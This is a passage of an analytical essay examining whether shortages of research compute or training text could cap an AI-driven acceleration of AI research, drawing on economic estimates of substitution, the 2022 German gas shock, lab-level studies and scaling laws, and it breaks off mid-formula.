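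AI laboratories can also run experiments that governments can't. A company could give one research team half as many chips as another for six months and compare their results, while no central bank can hold unemployment at 4% in half the country and 6% in the other half. But economists have decades of public data, whereas records of how AI laboratories use their chips are mostly private and cover only a few years. The laboratories' methods also change so fast that an estimate could be out of date within a year.

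The small effects in the weak-links model do not carry over to AI research either. Infinite software adds little to GDP in that model because software is only about 2% of GDP, but cognitive labour is a far larger share of AI research. If that share were half, with σ at 0.5, infinite cognitive labour would again at most double research output.

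## How long a limit takes to give way

Estimated limits often move, but a limit that takes ten years to move can still hold throughout a takeoff that would last one year without it. Suppose a shortage of research compute caps the pace of AI research at twice today's, and workarounds double that cap every ten years. The cap would reach four times today's pace after a decade but only 2.14 times after one year, so a forecast of a slow first year would be correct. Even the official estimate of the NAIRU (the unemployment rate below which inflation is expected to rise) fell by only about 0.2 percentage points a year between 2012 and 2019.

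Anyone answering a bottleneck argument about the next year or two therefore has to estimate how fast the cap will give way, since showing that it will eventually give way isn't enough.

### Why parameters move

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas gave a general reason why estimated parameters change. A model of the economy summarises people's decisions, such as how much of their income they spend. Those decisions depend partly on people's expectations, so a policy that changes the expectations also changes the model's parameters.

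One of his examples is a temporary tax. Suppose a household takes home 80 and spends 72, or 90% of it. The government then adds a tax of 5 that everyone knows will last a year. Because the tax is temporary, the household covers most of it by saving less, and spends 71 out of 75, or nearly 95%. An economist who relied on the old 90% would have predicted spending of 67.5.

Lucas accepted that economists' models forecast the next few quarters well, because forecasters kept adjusting them to fit their latest errors. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a new policy. The same problem arises with estimates of σ from AI laboratories, whose managers have decided how to split spending between chips and researchers while good researchers were scarce and expensive. An estimate from those years could fit the data well and still be wrong once AI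 can do the thinking cheaply. However, the critique gives no reason to assume that σ will rise, or that it will change soon. Lucas thought people usually adapt slowly, although they respond at once to a temporary tax.

When an input becomes scarce, its price rises and its users look for alternatives. They find more alternatives when they have more time, which economists call the Le Chatelier principle. A glassmaker probably can't switch a furnace from gas to fuel oil overnight, but may manage it in a few months. For the same input, σ can be close to zero over a week and much higher over ten years, so an estimate of σ means little without the period it covers.

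Scarcity also affects what people try to invent. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) describes two opposing forces. A high price makes it profitable to invent ways of using less of a scarce input, while a large market makes it profitable to invent things that use an abundant one. In the paper's model, the price matters more when σ is below 1, so inventors concentrate on the scarce input. That is also the case in which the scarce input sets a ceiling, so anyone who argues that chips will cap AI research should expect researchers to put a lot of effort into needing fewer chips. The theory cannot predict how quickly they would succeed.

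### Energy in the short run and the long run

Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson estimated the short-run and long-run responses for fossil fuels in *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012). They used annual American data from 1949 to 2009 on output, labour, capital, and the price and use of coal, oil and gas, leaving out fuel for private cars. In their CES production function, energy is one input and a combination of capital and labour is the other. Each input has its own level of technology, meaning how much businesses get out of a unit of that input.

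Nobody can observe these technology levels, so Hassler and colleagues looked for the σ that would make them change smoothly from year to year. When the price of oil jumped in 1973, businesses went on using about as much energy as before. If σ were 0.8, they should have cut back sharply, unless energy-saving technology fell steeply at the same time. It would then have had to rise by more than 50,000% between 1980 and 1998. Only values of σ below about 0.05 gave a believable history. The best estimate was 0.0044, with a standard error of 0.0127, so the data are consistent with anything from zero to about 0.03.

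American businesses, then, could hardly replace energy within a year, but they did much better over decades. Energy-saving technology improved by 0.15% a year before 1973 and by 2.44% a year afterwards. Over the 36 years to 2009, the faster rate gave businesses about 2.4 times as much from each unit of energy, whereas the slower rate would have given them about 5% more. Progress was quickest between 1973 and 1981, at 3.69% a year, but even that rate would make up for very little of a large shortage in its first year.

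Saving energy also seems to have slowed progress in other technology. In periods when the technology for capital and labour grew one percentage point faster, energy-saving technology grew about 1.2 points slower, as if a fixed number of researchers were moving between the two. This is only a correlation between two smoothed series, and American productivity may have slowed after 1973 for other reasons. But if the limited number of researchers does explain it, AI research should be able to adjust faster than the energy economy did, because a takeoff would greatly increase that number.

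The long-run estimates are much less certain than the short-run one because they depend on predicting what people will invent over decades. In their 2012 version, Hassler and colleagues projected that energy would eventually take about half of national income if oil remained the only source, and just under 30% if there was an alternative. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2019), in *Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity*, put the share for fossil energy at a little below 10%, compared with 100% if nobody aimed innovation at saving energy. In the version published in 2021, they call that share "modest". Short-run substitution was very low in all three.

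### Germany without Russian gas

Oil prices rose in 1973, but American businesses could still buy oil. Germany's loss of Russian gas in 2022 is a better test of what people can do within months when a supply stops. Before Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germany got about 55% of its gas from Russia, nearly all by pipeline, and it had no terminal where ships could unload liquefied gas.

Many Germans wanted to stop buying the gas, but business leaders warned this would be ruinous. The head of BASF, the world's largest chemical producer, asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz said "entire branches of industry would have to shut down", according to Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023). Studies paid for by trade unions and business associations predicted output would fall by 6% to 12%.

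In March 2022, *What if?*, by Bachmann, Baqaee and seven colleagues, gave a much milder forecast, estimating that a sudden stop to Russian energy imports would lower German output by 0.5% to 3% in the short run. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) uses the CES formula to explain the difference. The more severe forecasts came close to assuming that σ was zero. If σ is exactly zero, a 20% cut in gas lowers output by 20%, even though gas accounted for only about 1% of German spending, because a fifth of the country's workers and machines have nothing to work with. If σ is 0.05, the loss is 2.7%, and if σ is 1, it is 0.2%.

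That assumption was reasonable for a single factory, because a plant that makes ammonia from gas cannot quickly switch to another raw material. But Germany as a whole can import ammonia. When gas became expensive, BASF cut production at its main German site and made more elsewhere, including in the United States.

Bachmann and colleagues also had a way to check their answer without choosing a value for σ:

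loss ≈ average of gas's share of national spending before and after × size of the cut (in logarithms)

A 30% fall in gas supply is a fall of 0.36 in logarithms. The researchers assumed that soaring prices would raise gas's share of spending from 1.2% to 4.8%, an average of 3%. Multiplying 0.36 by 3% gives a loss of about 1%. For the loss to reach 10%, gas's share would have to rise above 50%, which is hard to believe.

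Russia made the decision for Germany by reducing the flow through its main pipeline in June 2022 and stopping it at the end of August. Compared with the same months of earlier years, Germany lost Russian gas equal to 41% of its consumption between July 2022 and March 2023. Other suppliers provided an extra 33%, and Germans used 20% less, with some of the gas going into storage. Industry cut its gas use by 26%, yet total industrial production declined only slightly. Gas's share of national spending roughly quadrupled. German output grew by almost 2% in 2022, despite shrinking by 0.4% in the last quarter, and then stayed flat for most of 2023.

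We can't observe how Germany would have done with Russian gas, so we can't tell from these figures whether it lost 1% or 3%. We can rule out a loss of 12%, because the economy would then have had to grow by around 12% with Russian gas. Some of the optimists were wrong too, expecting just before the final cutoff that power stations would use 45% less gas. The saving was 2%, partly because French nuclear plants were out of service and a drought had reduced hydropower.

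Moll and Schularick had both worked on the original forecast, so they were judging their own work. But Tarek Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, also concluded that the prediction had come true. He added that good policy was essential, because the model assumes that people still have a reason to save gas. Germany subsidised households according to their past consumption. When the price rose from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, a family that normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours got a credit of €1,040, but still saved the full 25 cents for each kilowatt-hour it didn't use. A price cap of 12 cents would have halved that incentive.

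Germany's winter averaged 2.9°C, slightly colder than the previous four, although critics have said that the country was lucky with the weather. Moll and colleagues attribute less than 13% of the fall in gas use in 2022 to mild temperatures, after allowing for the long-term warming trend. The same method gives about a fifth if temperatures are compared with the average of the previous ten years instead, so mild weather still doesn't explain most of the saving.

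The objection about imports is stronger. Germany replaced most of the missing gas by buying it elsewhere, so its economy only had to manage with a fifth less gas. Europe got much of its extra liquefied gas by outbidding other countries. One AI company could likewise get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but the world as a whole could not.

Heavy industry may have suffered lasting damage. Production in energy-intensive industries fell by nearly 20%, and in February 2023 BASF announced it would close one of the two ammonia plants at its main site. German output shrank slightly in both 2023 and 2024. Weak exports, Chinese competition and higher interest rates all contributed, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to gas. The forecast by Bachmann and colleagues covered only the first year.

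The German case, which people sometimes cite as evidence that bottlenecks hardly matter, has little bearing on the ceiling in an AI takeoff, because losing some of an input is different from trying to grow while that input stays fixed. With a σ of 0.05 and a share of 1%, a 20% loss of gas lowers output by only 2.7%. The same numbers put the CES ceiling at 1.27, so even with unlimited workers and machines, Germany could have produced at most 27% more without more gas or new technology. Compute is also far more than 1% of AI research. If its share were half, a 20% cut with the same σ would lower research input by 17%.

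The German case is better evidence about how people misjudge substitution. Experts who knew their own factories well greatly underestimated what the economy could do in six months. Similarly, an AI researcher may be right that an experiment needs a certain number of chips but underestimate how well the laboratory could adapt to having fewer.

### Adjustment times in AI

A laboratory that runs short of research compute has several ways to respond, and they take very different amounts of time.

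| Adjustment | Time it takes now | What AI labour could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Moving existing chips to research | Hours to weeks | Little, because it is already quick |
| Redesigning experiments | Days to months | Most of the thinking, but not the test runs |
| Building a data centre | Four months at best, often one to three years | Design, ordering and scheduling |
| Supplying it with power | Months with generators on site, often years through the grid | Engineering studies and permit applications |
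| Building a chip factory | Three to four years | Design and finding faults in production |

A company can quickly move its chips to experiments, but only once. If half its chips already run experiments, moving the rest would at most double its compute for experiments, and would leave no chips to serve paying customers or run the AI researchers.

Redesigning experiments has no such fixed limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, found ways to work with scarce compute. American export controls, introduced in October 2022, left it with chips that exchanged data more slowly than the best ones. Its engineers reorganised the work so that chips spent less time waiting for one another, and did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less computing. In December 2024 they released a model nearly as good as the best American ones of the time, after a final training run of about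 2.8 million chip-hours. Other laboratories were also making training more efficient, so DeepSeek would probably have made some of these improvements without the controls. The work also took human researchers about two years.

Construction times vary with how much a company will pay and what it can reuse. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days. It used an empty factory and brought in gas turbines on trailers because the grid could not supply enough power in time. Few sites offer such shortcuts. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical American power plant completed in 2023 took five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating. The chipmaker TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production at the end of 2024. Even in a finished factory, an advanced chip takes about three months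 to make.

Urgency can shorten these times a great deal. Germany opened its first terminal for liquefied natural gas on 17 December 2022, less than ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine. That winter, however, the new terminals supplied only about 3% of normal gas consumption. Germany got through mainly by using less gas and relying on existing pipelines and terminals elsewhere in Europe. If an AI takeoff lasts a year, laboratories will likewise depend mostly on better use of the chips they have.

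### Could AI labour shorten the delays?

One reply is that past adjustment times reflect how fast people work, and a takeoff would add millions of AI workers. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, an essay by an engineer who builds AI systems, applies this argument to physical equipment. An MRI scanner can cost over a million dollars, largely because specialists spend a lot of time designing and building a small number of complicated machines. If skilled labour were free, the essay argues, such equipment could become much cheaper and its stock could grow faster than ever before. Such growth is physically possible. A solar panel, for example, generates as much energy in about a year as it took to make.

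The argument is convincing about the long run. The essay notes that South Korea's stock of physical capital grew by about 13% a year at its fastest, and that China's electricity production grew by about 14% a year between 2004 and 2007. At those rates, a quantity doubles in a little over five years, so AI could push growth well above them without causing a hardware takeoff that lasts only months.

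But much of the skilled labour needed to build a machine or a factory is manual. AI systems without robots can plan the work of electricians and welders, but they can't replace them until there are enough capable robots, which factories also have to build. Suppose a data centre takes 24 months to build, including 8 months for design, permits and coordination. If AI eliminated those 8 months, the project would still take 16. For the project to take less than a year, AI would have to speed up the physical work as well.

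The same calculation gives a less favourable result for chip factories. If AI labour halved the three and a half years that TSMC needed in Arizona, a new factory would still take 21 months. By then, on the central estimates of Chan and colleagues, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast if no other bottleneck had appeared. New factories would therefore come too late to affect whether such a fast takeoff could happen.

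AI labour can start redesigning experiments much sooner, because that work is mostly thinking and happens inside the laboratory. Copies of a model can study old results, look for waste and compare thousands of designs before using any chips to run experiments. They still have to test the best ideas, and the central question about research compute is how many chips those tests need.

Companies are also already building data centres and factories because they expect AI to improve. If a takeoff begins in the next few years, many of these will open during it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has recently been more than doubling each year. A bottleneck argument can therefore reasonably treat the number of chips as fixed over three months, but not over three years.

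How long a takeoff lasts and how firmly the limits hold also affect each other. If there are too few chips for AI research to speed up tenfold in a year, the takeoff will last longer, which gives companies time to finish more data centres and then more factories. So a chip shortage could prevent a one-year takeoff but still allow a five-year one.

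## Judging the compute argument

AI researchers are poor at predicting from theory which changes to a training method will work, so they have to test them by training models, which takes chips. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 1,000 useful experiments a week. If it ran a million AI systems as researchers and each had one idea to test, testing every idea would take about 19 years.

Tom Davidson of Forethought, who rejects the compute argument, explains its strongest version. It accepts that a million researchers could pick out the best 1,000 ideas. But it holds that better choices make each experiment more valuable only until the experiments are as informative as they can be. After that, ideas still get harder to find, so each advance takes more experiments than the last, and a laboratory with a fixed number of chips slows down.

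Much of this is hard to dispute, but it is unclear how far better thinking can raise progress per experiment. The elasticity of substitution (σ) between research compute and cognitive labour is an attempt to quantify that.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of four AI laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their data cover 2014 to 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They assumed that a company buys whatever mix of chips and people gets its research done most cheaply. When chip time gets cheaper compared with researchers' pay, such a company buys more chip time per researcher, and the size of its response reveals σ:

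ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

Here K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is their average pay, and p is the price of a unit of compute. If pay doubles relative to the price of compute, research compute per staff member grows by a factor of 1.4 when σ is 0.5 and by a factor of six when σ is 2.58.

The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. That is well above 1, so research compute would not set a ceiling.

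Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which experiments have to grow along with the largest, or "frontier", training runs. The scarce input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which they calculated by dividing its research compute by its training compute. This adds one variable to the equation, training compute (T):

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln(T)

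The estimate of σ was now −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but with a standard error of 0.42, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero and consistent with values up to about 0.7. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments doesn't speed up research at all, but if it is 0.7 and the two inputs have equal weight, adding researchers alone could make research up to five times as fast.

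An example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose chip time becomes ten times cheaper, researchers' pay stays the same, and a laboratory ends up using 100 times as much chip time per researcher. It now spends ten times as much on chips per researcher, and by the first equation, σ is 2.

Now suppose that the laboratory's largest training run also became 100 times bigger and that experiments had to grow in proportion. Each experiment needs 100 times the chip time at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much. The laboratory still runs the same number of experiments per researcher, as if nothing could replace them, so σ is zero. The two calculations use the same purchases and differ only in whether they count them as chip time or as experiments.

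In Whitfill and Wu's model, a σ above 1 allows explosive growth if returns to research effort (r) are above 1, while a σ below 1 all but rules it out. If σ is exactly 1, progress has no ceiling, but growth is explosive only if r multiplied by labour's share of research is above 1. In 2025 Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Whitfill put compute's share at about two-thirds, which leaves a third for labour, so r would have to exceed 3. None of their own estimates of r was that high. Davidson has replied that his estimates already count compute as an input, and that he still thinks r is more likely than not to be high enough.

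Whitfill and Wu give one statistical reason to prefer the second equation. If the first were right, adding training compute to it should not have changed σ, but it changed σ completely. This is good evidence that the first equation leaves something out, but the second could be wrong too.

### Weak points in the data

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. In the second version, using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. If laboratories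 ran fewer near-frontier experiments as these became more expensive, the true σ is higher than the estimate.

Later evidence gives very different ratios. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final training runs, the ones that produced released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The figure was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. By this count, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs, instead of a third as much. Part of the gap probably comes from different definitions, because a company may count a large trial run as training.

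The ratio would affect σ if it changed over time, but the constant in the equation would absorb an error of the same factor every year. OpenAI's ratio seems to have changed. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, yet GPT-5 took less compute to train than the earlier GPT-4.5.

The other data are also rough. The staff numbers include people who do no research, and many of the pay figures come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as similar to the others, but it is below 1, so it implies a ceiling. The ceiling would be high, at more than 300 times today's pace with equal shares.

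Both researchers later worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the 2025 findings "inconclusive". That seems right. The estimate is 2.58 or −0.10 depending on what counts as an experiment, so anyone who quotes only one figure is relying on a choice of definition.

### What counts as an experiment

If better algorithms halve the computing needed to train a given model, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu argue that this does not relieve the shortage in their second version, because better algorithms improve frontier training runs by the same factor.

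Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 units of research compute and its largest training run takes 100, so it can run ten experiments at full scale. Then its algorithms become ten times as efficient. Training a model as good as last year's best now takes 10 units, so the laboratory could run 100 experiments on models of that quality. But it still puts 100 units into its largest run, which now produces a much better model. It can run only ten experiments at that scale, the same number as before.

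If A is algorithmic efficiency, K is a laboratory's total computing and T is the computing used in the largest run, the number of full-scale experiments is (A × K) / (A × T), and A cancels out. This is true by definition, because an experiment counts as near-frontier if it uses some fixed fraction of the computing in the largest run. No improvement in algorithms can therefore change how many such experiments a laboratory can run.

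The definition leaves open whether progress needs such experiments. A laboratory could pause improvements to its largest models and use its more efficient algorithms to run more and more experiments on models of last year's quality. If it learned as much from those, better algorithms would increase both inputs: the number of AI researchers that its chips can run and the number of experiments they can do. When both inputs double, research input doubles whatever σ is. Explosive growth would then require only that r is above 1, even if the two inputs could not replace each other.

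That conclusion depends on algorithmic efficiency improving equally fast for experiments and for automated researchers. Experiments mostly involve training models, while automated researchers are models that have already been trained, so a technique that reduces the compute needed for one may do little for the other. If σ is below 1, the input that improves more slowly limits overall progress.

So whether compute caps the takeoff depends heavily on how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones.

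### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

Davidson thinks abundant AI researchers could learn a great deal by running experiments at a smaller scale, designing them better, stopping the unpromising ones early and coming up with better ideas to test. Washing-machine factories have no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so he expects estimates of σ from manufacturing to be too low for AI research.

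A sceptic can accept every item on this list and still question how large the total gain would be. If a laboratory learns nothing from half of its experiments, running only the useful ones would double its progress, but only once. The AI researchers Davidson asked about the total have never worked with thousands of brilliant assistants, so they could not answer from experience.

Davidson also points out that AIs doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous, while economists' estimates of σ mostly reflect changes in the number of workers. Eight human AI researchers compared a laboratory whose staff were all as good as its median employee with one whose staff were all as good as its best. Their median guess was that the second would progress six times as fast. If that is even roughly right, thinking matters far more than a σ near zero would allow. But these are guesses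 about differences between people, and they may not extend to minds much better than the best researcher.

σ tends to be higher over longer periods, since reorganising around whatever has become abundant takes time. Factories may need decades, but Davidson also argues that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They could write the plan that quickly, but finding out whether the new way of working produces better models would take experiments, and the chips limit how fast those can run.

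He adds that a laboratory needs only one low-compute route to better AI. For example, it could improve the software that gives a finished model tools and breaks its work into steps, or have models produce training data for their successors. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways such a route can stop producing gains. First, some improvements have a low maximum. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Second, the total cost may be the sum of several parts, only some of which AI can reduce. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI cuts that part's cost to zero, training still costs half as much as before, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other part. They call the result a "growth spurt".

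Davidson's best argument is historical. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments. If algorithmic progress depended on these experiments, it should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the sceptic's best answer to that argument in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

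First they took a small modern language model and removed improvements from it one at a time, measuring how much more computing it needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved less than half the computing. All of them together, including the change from an older network called the LSTM, made training about 8 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate effects would have given 22 times, so the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for inventions they could not test still left the total below 100 times.

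Then they trained models of different sizes. The improvements made since 2017 helped small and large models about equally. But the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 8 times as efficient as the earlier LSTM design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one, and the gap kept widening with more computing. If that trend continues up to the amount of computing that notable models typically used in 2023, the Transformer is about 350 times as efficient at that scale. A change in how developers balance the size of a model against the amount of training data multiplies efficiency by another 3.7, a gain that also grows with scale.

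Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in this way. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain comes from the two changes that depend on scale. A developer who had stayed at a small scale throughout would have seen a gain of only about 20-fold.

This considerably weakens Davidson's historical argument. Even as near-frontier experiments became rarer, algorithmic progress could look steady because laboratories kept increasing their compute, and each increase got more out of the same two discoveries. During software-only acceleration the number of chips stays fixed, so these gains would stop. Estimates of r that rely on the measured rate of algorithmic progress have the same problem, since they overstate what research alone can achieve if much of that progress came from growing compute.

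The study also shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data. It worked well at the sizes they had tested, but it recommended too little data for larger models. DeepMind published a better rule in 2022, and later work traced the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments. An invention could even make small models worse and large ones better, and a laboratory that tested only small models would then discard it.

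Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale by comparing models of several sizes, all with at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A million careful AI researchers could do the same for every new idea, which is roughly what Davidson expects. Extending the trend is the weak step, because the figure of 350 comes from models far smaller than those it describes, and better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. The study also stops at 2023, before developers began training models heavily through practice on problems with checkable answers, and it includes no experiments on better training data.

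Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that laboratories may have found inventions that work best at large scale because they expected more chips every year and had little reason to look for anything else. With a fixed number of chips, researchers would look for ways to get more out of the computing they have, as American businesses did with energy after 1973. If so, the record of the past decade gives too pessimistic a picture of a takeoff on fixed chips, but we don't know by how much.

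### Are chips and researchers in balance today?

The usual ceiling calculation sets both research compute and cognitive labour to 1 today and weights them equally. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects that this assumes the two are currently in balance, which would be very unlikely if σ were low. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments has grown about 100-millionfold since 2012, while labour in leading AI research has grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

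The numbers support him. Suppose σ is 0.5, compute and labour have equal weights and are in balance today, and labour has grown 1,000-fold since 2012. Compute would then have been so much scarcer than labour in 2012 that a laboratory could have dismissed 9,999 of every 10,000 researchers and lost only about 9% of its research input. Nobody who remembers the field in 2012 would believe that. A low σ also implies that companies should have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips as chips became cheaper, but they spent a growing share.

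To illustrate the problem, Greenblatt imagines a company that has today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks at a tenth of the normal speed. Someone at that company could set both inputs to 1, apply the same formula, and conclude that even billions of geniuses would make progress only about four times as fast. But real laboratories already make progress far more than four times as fast as that company would.

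Davidson found this convincing as an argument against the simple model, but he also worked out a reply for the sceptic. If the scarce input is near-frontier experiments instead of chip time, its supply has stayed about level or fallen a little, rather than growing 100-millionfold. Davidson guesses that effective labour, after allowing for duplicated work, has meanwhile grown perhaps tenfold. A tenfold change in the ratio would make experiments somewhat scarcer than before, but researchers would still be useful. Companies choose how much to spend on each input, which would explain why the two are roughly balanced today. They currently pay enormous salaries to the best researchers, who complain that they don't have enough chips, so both inputs still seem valuable.

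Greenblatt's objection has some force even against this version. He imagines a laboratory that has OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. He expects it to make progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If faster and better thinking helps that much up to the level of today's staff, it would be odd for the benefit to stop exactly there. The sceptic has to reply that the slow laboratory's chips would mostly sit idle because its staff couldn't write experiments fast enough to use them, whereas OpenAI's chips are already busy.

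Compute arguments that take a σ from manufacturing and apply it to chip time conflict with the history of the field, so a reader can put them aside. The version based on near-frontier experiments is still viable, and Gundlach and colleagues give it real support, but it depends on small experiments being a poor substitute for large ones. The evidence on that so far is mixed, and it is too thin to show whether compute would cap progress at twice today's pace or fifty times.

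### Experiments on compute and labour

In 2025 Ho and Whitfill argued that more theory and analysis of old data would add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They proposed randomly giving researchers compute budgets of different sizes to see how much each group discovers. They also suggested testing how well improvements found in small training runs work in large ones, and measuring how much of past progress came from better training data. They admitted that testing ideas at the frontier takes a frontier laboratory's chips, so few organisations could do it.

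The size of the change matters a great deal in such a trial. The table shows how much research input should rise when a team gets more cognitive labour but no more chips, if the two inputs start in balance.

| σ | Twice the labour | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.8 | 1.39 times | 2.7 times | 5.3 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |

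Doubling a team's staff would hardly help test the compute argument, because no one can measure research precisely enough to tell a 33% gain from a 41% gain. A hundredfold increase would give a much clearer answer. That is impossible with human researchers, but a laboratory could do it with AI researchers, at least for the parts of the work that AI can handle.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed randomised trials of labour and compute among the data they wanted, so the question was open more than a year after Whitfill and Wu's estimates. They suggest two cheaper substitutes: varying AI labour instead of human labour, and asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The survey would be quick, but managers would have to distinguish the small differences shown in the first column of the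 table, and their answers would describe only today's laboratories.

A test that METR published in July 2026 comes close to a trial of this kind. It measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, as they spent more money. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Returns to spending on human labour, which cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, fell much more slowly. This gives the sceptic little support, because experiments on such a small model are cheap and people with access to similar experiments kept finding improvements. The agents seem to have run out of good ideas before they ran out of compute. The test also doesn't separate the two inputs, since the spending covered both the agents and their experiments.

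Some recent forecasts leave out a possible shortage of chips for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how AI takes over research tasks and finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. The model counts only the chips that run AI researchers, and Tadepalli states this omission. Someone who thinks such a shortage is likely should therefore treat 49% as too high.

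## Judging the data argument

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people have written. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the largest training sets held about 2 trillion words in 2022 and were growing by more than 50% a year, while the world's stock of text was growing by about 7% a year. If both trends continue, AI developers will run out of new text. According to the data argument, AI progress must then slow, however many chips and researchers they have.

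The stock of text is finite, but its size is an estimate. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues put the stock of text of all qualities at between about 70 trillion and 70,000 trillion words. The amount of text that a training run needs is also an estimate. The argument also assumes that nothing else can replace human text, a premise that people often leave out.

### How much text does a training run need?

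The computing used in training follows a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads, each about 0.8 of an English word). The rule is mostly a count of operations, since training takes about six per parameter for each token. It doesn't determine whether a developer with a fixed budget should train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more.

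OpenAI's 2020 rule and DeepMind's 2022 correction differ sharply on how to divide extra computing between larger models and more text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) concluded that most of it should go into larger models. With ten times the computing, a developer should make the model about 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which drew on training runs for more than 400 models, found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in computing. Its results work out to about 20 tokens of text per parameter.

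The table shows how much text each rule implies for the same budget.

| Training budget, in operations | Tokens needed by the 2020 rule | Tokens needed by the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ | 0.33 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| 5.76 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 trillion | 15 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 6 trillion | 400 trillion |

The top row shows the compute budget of Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, close to what the 2020 rule recommends. DeepMind then used the same budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% of the answers right and Gopher got 60.0%.

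Part of the 2020 error came from how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled their training runs. A training run makes large adjustments to the model at first and small ones near the end, on a schedule planned for its full length. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and took some of their results partway through, before the small adjustments, which made training on less text look worse than it is. They therefore overestimated how much text small budgets require and underestimated how quickly that amount grows as budgets rise.

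The bottom row shows roughly the largest budget for which Epoch AI, a research group, thinks there is enough human text. Under the 2020 rule, a run of that size would need only about 6 trillion tokens, so there would be no shortage. The comparison is a little unfair to Kaplan and colleagues, who expected their equations to break down long before that scale. But anyone who used the best numbers available in 2020 to make a data argument would have concluded that the supply of text hardly mattered.

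The newer ratio is not exact either. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

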